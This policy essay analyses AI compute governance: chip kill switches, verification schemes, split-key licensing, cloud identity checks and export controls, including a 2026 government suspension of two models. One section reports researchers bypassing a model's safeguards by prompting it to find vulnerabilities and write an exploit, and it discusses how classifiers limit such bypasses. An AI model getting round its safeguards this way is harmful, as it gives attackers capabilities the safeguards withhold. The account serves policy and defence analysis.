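*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) considers a chip with a second processor that checks the main processor's computations for signs of misuse. Ball sees an attraction in this, because the chip could monitor people who run open-weight models on their own machines, which the models' developers cannot do. But he argues that it would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all AI computing on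 those chips.

Ball cites a more recent case than Clipper. In 1994, Congress required telephone companies to build in access for lawful wiretaps. Thirty years later, hackers linked to China broke into American telephone networks, and Ball says they did so partly through that access. He also predicts that inspection would drive some AI use into an underground market, since people can already run capable models on their own hardware.

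This is a strong case against chips that inspect computations. Anyone who gained the inspector's access, such as a spy or a later government, could see what the inspector sees. The argument is weaker against a simple lock, which need not read anybody's work. The main danger of a lock is sabotage, as Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued in August 2025. It calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and points out that the company's processors run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without conditions. Its examples also apply mainly to a lock on every processor, because a rule limited to data-centre chips would not affect most scanners.

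The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports chip security, replies that the location checks in the Chip Security Act would need only a software update, could not read the work on a chip, and would leave the data with companies unless those companies found evidence of smuggling. This is a good answer to the charge that timed signals are a new Clipper Chip. It does not address Ball's objection to chips that examine computations, and it does not defend expiring licences, which the group is not proposing.

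In January 2024, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank that supports such controls, asked whether the government could change export rules through a simple software update to chips. In a second report that December, CNAS (2024) backed more research on security features in hardware but criticised Clipper for its "severe privacy and security vulnerabilities". Supporters and critics of these controls therefore agree that Clipper was flawed, but they disagree about which new designs resemble it.

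Clipper's failure should give opponents of locks on AI chips little reassurance. Customers could ignore Clipper because free software did the same job, but software cannot replace a data-centre processor, and Nvidia dominates that market. If Nvidia had to build a lock into its next generation of chips, most buyers would get it whether they wanted it or not. In the longer run, foreign buyers might switch to Chinese chips. CSIS describes suspicions in China that Nvidia's H20 could track users or be shut down remotely, which Nvidia strongly denied. Buyers who already have such suspicions are unlikely to welcome a chip with a known lock.

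### Proving compliance without revealing the work

The simplest way for designers to make misuse harder is to leave locks and monitors out of consumer hardware. If a laptop has no lock, officials can't activate one later by reinterpreting a promise never to do so. This exclusion may come under pressure, though, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

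A second approach lets an owner prove one fact about a computation and keep the rest private. Yonadav Shavit designed such a scheme for large training runs. It does not apply to consumer devices. From time to time, firmware on each data-centre chip saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the order of the data. Inspectors later take the logs from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show that the training described in the transcript produces those fingerprints. If it does, the inspectors can check whether the run broke an agreed limit.

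Inspectors need to check only a small random sample of chips. Suppose a secret training run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 registered chips and left a snapshot on each. If inspectors checked 300 chips at random, or 0.3% of the total, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding the run. This works only if the registry is complete, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

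Checking a transcript requires repeating parts of the training without letting the checker steal the model. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without disclosing its contents, but Shavit judged this method too inefficient at this scale. He proposed that both sides agree on a neutral group of computers to do the checking. A developer would then have to trust those computers, rather than the inspector, with its secrets. Ansari puts the scheme in the "requires R&D" category, and Shavit left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work.

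Chips could also provide evidence of what they ran. The H100 has a protected area that shields code and data even from the machine's owner and can produce signed statements about what ran there. A developer might use these statements to prove that training stayed below a limit. Ansari reports that the feature did not yet work across the many chips a frontier model needs, and that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protected areas in Intel processors.

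*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor the data going in and out. It could certify how much computing a training run used, or that certain operations never took place, without disclosing the model. The paper recommends publishing the circuit designs so that outsiders can check for hidden functions.

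Up to that point the device only helps an owner make credible promises. But the guarantee processor could also enforce rules, and anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could have the power to write them. A company could use the same hardware to reassure its customers, and a government could use it to stop certain work. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues that such hardware would make oversight more private and transparent. That is plausible compared with having inspectors read a company's code, but much less so compared with no inspection at all. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists tamper resistance and the privacy of chip owners as open problems.

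### Splitting the keys

Privacy does not protect a user from a shutdown. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, addresses that danger as he proposes a way to halt AI in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

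In Petrie's design, each block requires a signature on its own random number, which stops people from reusing old licences but also lets the authority refuse one customer. Buterin's bodies would instead publish a single weekly approval, with the same signatures for every chip in the world, that anybody could copy and pass on. They could therefore stop all industrial AI chips or none. Officials who wanted to silence one company would have to shut down their own country's data centres as well. For the same reason, the bodies could not stop a single dangerous project without stopping everyone.

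Requiring all three signatures also gives each body a veto. Designers can weaken that veto by giving keys to more bodies than the number of signatures required. Suppose five bodies hold keys and any three signatures are enough. If the chip stops when it receives a signed order, three holders must collude to shut it down. If it stops when its licence lapses, it will keep running when two holders refuse to renew, because the other three can still sign, but a third refusal will stop it. In general, with *n* holders and *k* signatures required, it takes *k* holders to issue a stop order and *n* − *k* + 1 to make the licence lapse.

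| Signatures required | Holders who must collude to order a shutdown | Holders who must refuse to cause one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 3, as Buterin suggests | 3 | 1 |

A higher threshold therefore guards against a malicious order but makes an expiring licence more likely to lapse, whether through malice or by accident. If each holder independently failed to sign one week in a hundred, requiring signatures from all three of three holders would stop the chips in about 3% of weeks, or about three times every two years. Requiring any three of five would stop them about once in 2,000 years.

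Those calculations assume that the key holders are independent, but Clipper's were not. NIST and the Treasury held separate halves of each key, but both answered to the same president. Five agencies of one government would offer little more protection, and the same is true of five international bodies if one country paid for three of them. Ansari rates control by several key holders as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, or settled who would choose the holders or what a chip should do when one of them doesn't respond.

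### What a later law could change

None of these designs can stop a legislature from changing the rule that the chip enforces. A guarantee processor that certifies a limit of 10^26 operations today could enforce 10^24 after an update, with no new hardware. CNAS presented easy updating as an advantage, and it is one for a regulator who has set a threshold badly, but it would be just as useful to a government that wanted to widen the rule. Split keys would slow such a change only if their holders could lawfully refuse to sign, and a government can order any holder on its territory to sign.

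Engineers could prevent anyone from rewriting the rule by building it permanently into the circuitry, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it. Even then, a later law could require different keys or a lower limit in the next generation of chips.

*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, July 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill would not require locks in chips. If chips already had them, though, a later version could let the department enforce its orders through the hardware, without waiting for the company to comply or for a court to hear its objections.

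The cryptographer Phil Zimmermann raised the same problem about escrowed keys in 1996, in Senate testimony that Jarvis and Martin quote. He said that democracies sometimes elect very bad people and can normally remove them, but that the wrong technology could let such a government watch every move its opponents made. A lock on data-centre chips could deny opponents the computing they rent, though it would not reveal their moves. If the existing law left the grounds for refusal vague, a government that inherited the lock would not need a new law to start using it this way.

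## Identity checks on people who use cloud computing and AI services

A government can cut someone off from computing power by telling the companies that rent out computers whom they may serve, without requiring restrictions built into the chips. To comply, a company has to verify its customers' identities, as a bank does when it opens an account. The company then has a record of what each named customer rents.

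The most detailed American plan for keeping identity records on cloud customers is the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). It aimed to help investigators trace foreign hackers who work from rented American servers, and to alert the government when a foreigner trained an AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

### What the 2024 draft required

The draft covered any service that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It set no minimum size and included free trials, so it applied to a student renting a small web server as well as to a customer renting ten thousand AI chips.

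A provider would first have to separate American customers from foreign ones. For a company, it would have to look for each "beneficial owner", meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Five founders with 20% each, for example, would count only if they exercised substantial control.

Americans and anyone else physically in the United States were exempt from the rest of the rule. But a provider had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed the exemption, rather than just take their word for it. Every customer would therefore have faced some kind of check, even though the rule was about foreigners.

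From each foreign customer or owner, the provider had to obtain:

- a full legal name and street address
- the places from which the customer would use the service
- a means of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit

The last item is the most revealing. An internet address usually shows a person's rough location, so a log of visits could show which city a customer was in on a given day and when they were working.

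Under the draft, providers could verify this information with documents, by other means, or both. Each had to set out in writing when it would refuse a customer it couldn't verify, and when it would restrict, monitor or close the account. It had to keep the customer's records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and protect them from staff who didn't need them. One stated purpose of the draft was to make it easier for law enforcement to request those records.

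Providers would have sent the government a yearly certificate describing their checks, with the number of customers and details of any accounts they had failed to verify, but they would not routinely have sent the whole customer list. If a foreign customer used the service to train a large AI model, the provider would have had to report the customer's name, payment details and log-ins within 15 days, along with the estimated number of operations. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later. Its list of worrying uses included spreading "disinformation or misinformation", which concerns speech more than hacking.

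The Commerce Secretary could also ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner, or for people in a whole country, if there were "reasonable grounds" to link them to malicious cyber activity. The Secretary had to explain the decision in an unclassified document and tell Congress within 10 days, and the measure would lapse after a year unless renewed. These are real limits, but the procedure gave the excluded customer no hearing, and a ban on a country would affect many people who had done nothing wrong.

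Providers could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse. When deciding whether to approve a programme, the Secretary would consider how far the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators. This would have given companies a commercial reason to hand over information that no court had ordered them to produce.

AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, more than a year after it was published. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the rule's AI provisions. The identity checks kept part of their legal basis because they also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021. In 2026, the government attached customer checks to the chips instead.

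### Customer checks that come with the chips

In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exporters that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the recipient must run "rigorous" identity checks to keep military users and other banned parties from accessing the chips remotely.

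The exporter must also give the US government a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. The condition has no minimum size, so a small start-up in Shanghai could be reported to the US government because of the cloud company it rents from. A recipient that rents out the chips also needs permission before it gives the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application.

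These conditions apply only when someone exports a chip. The Bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls this a dangerous loophole. It does undercut the export ban, because a model trained on rented chips is no less capable than one trained on chips the developer owns.

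The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Act would let the Bureau require licences for remote access and punish violations. As a condition, officials must determine that use of the technology "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). This limits the power somewhat, but the same officials would decide whether they had met the condition.

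The version of the Act that Representative Michael Lawler offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026 defines remote access broadly, as access over a network by "a foreign person", not just by a company from a rival state. In export law, that term normally includes students and workers on temporary visas, even inside the United States. The Act would not itself order identity checks, but a cloud company could hardly comply without finding out which of its users were foreign. The definition also includes negligent access, which would give companies a reason to ask more questions than necessary.

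The Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*, and had not become law by mid-November. A milder bill from June would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

### The remote access rule of November 2026

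The Bureau of Industry and Security then used its existing powers to issue *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The rule exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

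Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, the measure that export rules use for single chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work as a unit, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across linked buildings.

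Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports. The government considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

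| | Status | Who has to check | Whose identity matters | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft cloud rule, January 2024 | Still a proposal in March 2025 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers and owners, after a check on who is foreign | None |
| Chip licence conditions, January 2026 | In force | Exporters of H200-class chips, and the recipients in China or Macau | Banned parties, and remote users from the eight listed places | None |
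| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Companies that Commerce decides to regulate | Foreign persons using controlled technology over a network | For Commerce to decide |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | Data centres abroad, and chip exporters | Companies based in, or with a parent in, Macau or an embargoed country | About 760 H200s |

Of the four rules, the November rule is the least likely to apply to an individual. It depends on where a company has its headquarters rather than on a person's nationality, and hardly anyone rents 760 AI chips for private use. But the threshold determines which data centres need a licence, and operators cannot tell which customers count towards it without asking all of them who owns them. The Bureau expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including on indirect ownership.

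Officials have plenty of discretion because they review licence applications case by case. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau put the rule into force while inviting comments until January 2027. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, in line with the Bureau's position since 2009, have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

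### Identity checks for AI models

Most people use AI through a finished service rather than by renting chips. The companies that run these services introduced many of the identity checks themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking developers for government-issued identification before they could use some of its advanced models in their own software. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned developer could not simply open another account with the same passport.

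In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by groups from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operated. The November rule has a similar ownership test, but Anthropic adopted its own more than a year earlier and had no legal duty to do so. A company's refusal can be as final for the customer as a government's, and the customer usually has no official to appeal to.

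Nationality is harder to check than ownership. If the law requires a company to prevent foreign nationals from accessing a model, as a US order did for two models in 2026, the company can't tell which users to block without learning the nationality of every user, including citizens.

Customers' names become more sensitive when the company also keeps what they typed. Anthropic retains data from its strongest models for 30 days. The security argument for retention is that an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that look innocent individually, and an investigator may spot the pattern only by reading them together. Thirty days is much shorter than the two years in the 2024 draft, but the draft concerned records of customers' identities, and a month of conversations may reveal far more about someone's health, work or politics.

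A company can't guarantee that it will delete data on schedule, because a court can order it to keep the data. In May 2025, an American court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the requirement lasted until September. The order wasn't meant as surveillance, but it made OpenAI keep private conversations that users believed they had erased.

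### South Korea's real-name law

In July 2007, after several notorious cases of online abuse, South Korea began requiring large websites nationwide to verify users' identities before letting them post. The law first covered portals with more than 300,000 visitors a day and news sites with more than 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 and applied it to sites of all kinds.

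Site operators generally checked a user's name against their resident registration number, which has 13 digits and is given by the state to every citizen. People could still write under a nickname, but the operator knew who they were and had to keep the verification data until six months after a post was removed.

Under the law, abusive comments fell only slightly, from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% a year later, according to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University found a larger drop, with swearing and similar behaviour falling by as much as 30% overall. But the drop came mainly from people who posted only once or twice, and the heaviest commenters hardly changed how they posted.

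In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included registration numbers, which Koreans could not then change. The law contributed to the danger by giving sites a legal reason to keep collecting these numbers, though many had done so before it existed.

In January 2009, prosecutors arrested a blogger known as Minerva after obtaining his identity from the portal Daum. His gloomy economic forecasts had embarrassed the government. A court acquitted him in April. The case suggests that the real-name law was used for political ends but doesn't prove it, because investigators might have traced him through his internet address without the law.

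On 23 August 2012 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court held the law unconstitutional. They accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim, but saw no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined meaningfully, partly because users could move to foreign sites that did not check identities. The state also had less restrictive remedies. It could trace offenders by internet address, have posts removed, and let victims sue for damages. The judges weighed the law's doubtful benefit against the silencing of people who feared retaliation, the exclusion of foreigners and of Koreans abroad who had no registration number, and the risk that the stored identities would leak.

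China still requires real names online. South Korea is the more useful precedent for democracies because its law had a widely supported purpose, independent courts reviewed it, and it produced five years of results.

The Korean evidence is most relevant to proposals to identify every user of an AI service. These proposals address a different harm from public insults, and stopping one serious cyberattack could justify more intrusion than removing a few rude comments. But the checks could have a similar weakness, because hackers who already steal passwords and card numbers can also steal identities, while law-abiding users would provide their own.

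### Who loses access

An identity check that works poses the greatest risk to users who rely on anonymity, such as a journalist who rents a server to receive leaked documents or someone who asks a chatbot about leaving a violent partner. Few of these users are completely anonymous now, because the company often has an email address or a payment record, but they are still protected by some uncertainty about who they are. Linking their accounts to a passport would remove that uncertainty, and the fear of being identified could deter them from using the service even if nobody ever looked at the record.

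Identity checks can reject foreign residents who are entitled to the service. Korean websites were designed for citizens' identity numbers, and many could not process the different numbers that the state issued to foreign residents. The 2024 draft would have treated foreigners in the United States like citizens once they showed that they were in the country. Under the Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, a doctoral student on a visa could count as a foreign person even when working in the same laboratory as American colleagues. The university might then have to separate the student's account from theirs or apply for a licence.

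People without documents may be unable to complete the check. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. The 2024 draft let providers use evidence other than documents, but it required every foreign customer to have a home or business address. The only alternative was a military post office box, which would not help a refugee in a camp.

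When a service collects identity documents, even people who pass the check risk having them leaked. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had gained access through a contractor to photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many had sent the photographs to prove their age.

### Where to set the threshold

These losses shrink quickly if the check applies only to large customers. The table shows by how much, assuming for illustration that renting an H200 costs $3 an hour.

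| The check applies above | Approximate cost | Who is caught |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Nothing | Anyone who opens an account, even for a free trial |
| One H200 for two weeks | $1,000 | Students and hobbyists adapting a published model |
| 760 H200s at once, as in the November rule | $1.6 million a month | AI companies and a few large research projects |
| 10^26 operations, as in the 2023 order | $200 million in all | A handful of frontier developers |

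The security case for identity checks is strongest in the bottom two rows. About 760 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. A government has good reason to want to know whether a rival state's company is doing this on rented machines. Such customers negotiate contracts and already give their names, so checking them reduces their privacy only slightly. South Korea's threshold was based on the size of the website rather than what each user did, so it applied to everyone who posted on a popular site.

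A high threshold for identity checks misses small-scale misuse, such as removing Llama 2 Chat's safety training for $200. Lowering the threshold to catch such misuse would subject millions of ordinary customers to checks and still miss anyone using a home computer. It would be more proportionate to check only people who ask for a particular dangerous capability, such as a version of a model with fewer restrictions on cyberattacks.

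Customers can also split their orders. A customer who wants 760 chips could rent ten from each of 76 unrelated companies, and no company would see a large order. This matters more for running many copies of a finished model than for training, because the copies don't need fast connections between them, while training works best on closely connected chips. To detect this, providers would have to pool their customer records, including those of people below the limit.

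As hardware improves, fewer chips could be needed to reach the limit, even if officials change nothing. The November rule sets the limit as a total score rather than a number of chips, so if a later chip scored four times as much as an H200, about 190 of them would reach it. Unless the Bureau raises the limit, universities and mid-sized companies will at some point start to reach it.

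## Government approval of who may use an AI model

In 2026 the US government began to decide which customers could use particular AI models, going beyond asking who those customers were. Congress had not passed a licensing law. Officials relied on a programme they described as voluntary and on one private letter, which led a company to shut off its two newest models for everyone.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company itself imposed the first restriction on access by sharing the model only with a small group of partners, who would use it to defend computer systems. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, traces the government's involvement to that announcement.

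### Executive Order 14409

President Trump at first postponed an executive order on advanced AI releases because, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts, he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure with these steps:

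1. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests models' hacking skills against a classified benchmark, and its director decides which of them count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

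The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a date by which anyone else must get access. If both sides agreed, a model could remain restricted to trusted partners indefinitely. Officials originally planned on 90 days, and the cut to 30 did much to win over industry sceptics.

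The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section, so it does not rule out licensing AI under other legal powers. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

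On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to the defensive partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all its customers. It kept its other models running.

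Anthropic told the public about the letter. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the department had sent it, but the government did not publish the text.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The letter did not mention Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, and the public could not use it for another four days.

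The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments that the company made at the same time:

- to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, for testing before release
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways of bypassing the safeguards, and share the fixes
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
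- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic does not say whether the government required any of these in return for lifting the controls. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He did not define the word, which could cover much more than computer security.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

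On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. Officials had delayed the launch by about 12 days without issuing an order.

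The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Developers therefore know at least some of what the government expects of them, but their customers and newcomers to the industry do not.

When Anthropic got its models back, it had asked for regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer and for a transparent process for government involvement in releases. The framework is instead voluntary and unpublished.

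### A private letter under export law

Export law allows the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. It does this by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are confidential and often precede a public rule. Confidentiality is justified when a public warning would prompt a buyer to stock up.

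Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the 2018 export-control law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

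The letter was new in treating remote use of a model as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The letter contradicted the department's position, held since 2009 and still on its website, that remote use is not an export. The pending Remote Access Security Act also implied that officials lacked the power to treat it as one.

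It was also the first time that the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only weights. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a manual for sharpening knives. The department did not say in its letter what that other item was for the model.

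The letter departed most from precedent in the number of people it affected. Earlier letters dealt with specific buyers, and the regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries. This letter applied to every foreigner, so a nurse in Canada needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

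Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Courts are often reluctant to rule on an order that no longer applies, so the department's reading of its powers may never be tested in court. Mayer Brown notes that the department had a more orderly option. It could have published an entry in the export rules' holding category for new technologies, which would have shown every developer what level of ability worried the government.

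### The reported bypass

The government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders have to reconstruct the security case. It starts from the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. If someone had found a way to remove them altogether, anyone with an account could have attacked a hospital or a bank with the model's help.

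Researchers at Amazon, one of the companies in Anthropic's defensive programme, reported finding a way around some of the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official who heard this could not immediately tell what else the method could get the model to do, and a company can switch off a model on its own servers while someone investigates. This is a reasonable argument for a brief suspension, but it doesn't explain why the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence.

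Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least powerful. The company argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that resist every attempt to bypass them.

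The accounts conflict on how serious the problem was. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, says the warning to officials concerned access to the model's full hacking abilities, including the discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known. Amazon's report is not public, and Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem. But the government restored access after a fix aimed at one technique, which fits Anthropic's account better.

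It matters whether a bypass is narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole range. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block anything suspicious. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor bypass unlocks only requests of that kind. The company says that Amazon's method did no more than this, and that nobody had found a universal bypass by the end of June.

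The company has since proposed that the industry score each bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two because it needed little more than a plain request. Officials and companies could still disagree about the total score, but they would be using the same criteria.

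To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The shutdown also hurt defenders. The digital-rights group EFF cites an open letter in which cybersecurity experts complained that the controls kept them from using the best models to find weaknesses before attackers did.

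### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Critics suspected another motive because the government was already in court with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background, which is mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

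That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage military systems. Or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide the model without limits.

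Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. No other American company has received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case summary covering events to October.

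The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded their powers. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had been hostile in the press. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential, and with the fact that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract just after the ban. She set aside the designation challenged in that case and the ban on contractors.

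The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sided instead with the government over a separate designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation because it did not want judges managing the supply of AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports the majority's view that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that he had not violated the Constitution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label.

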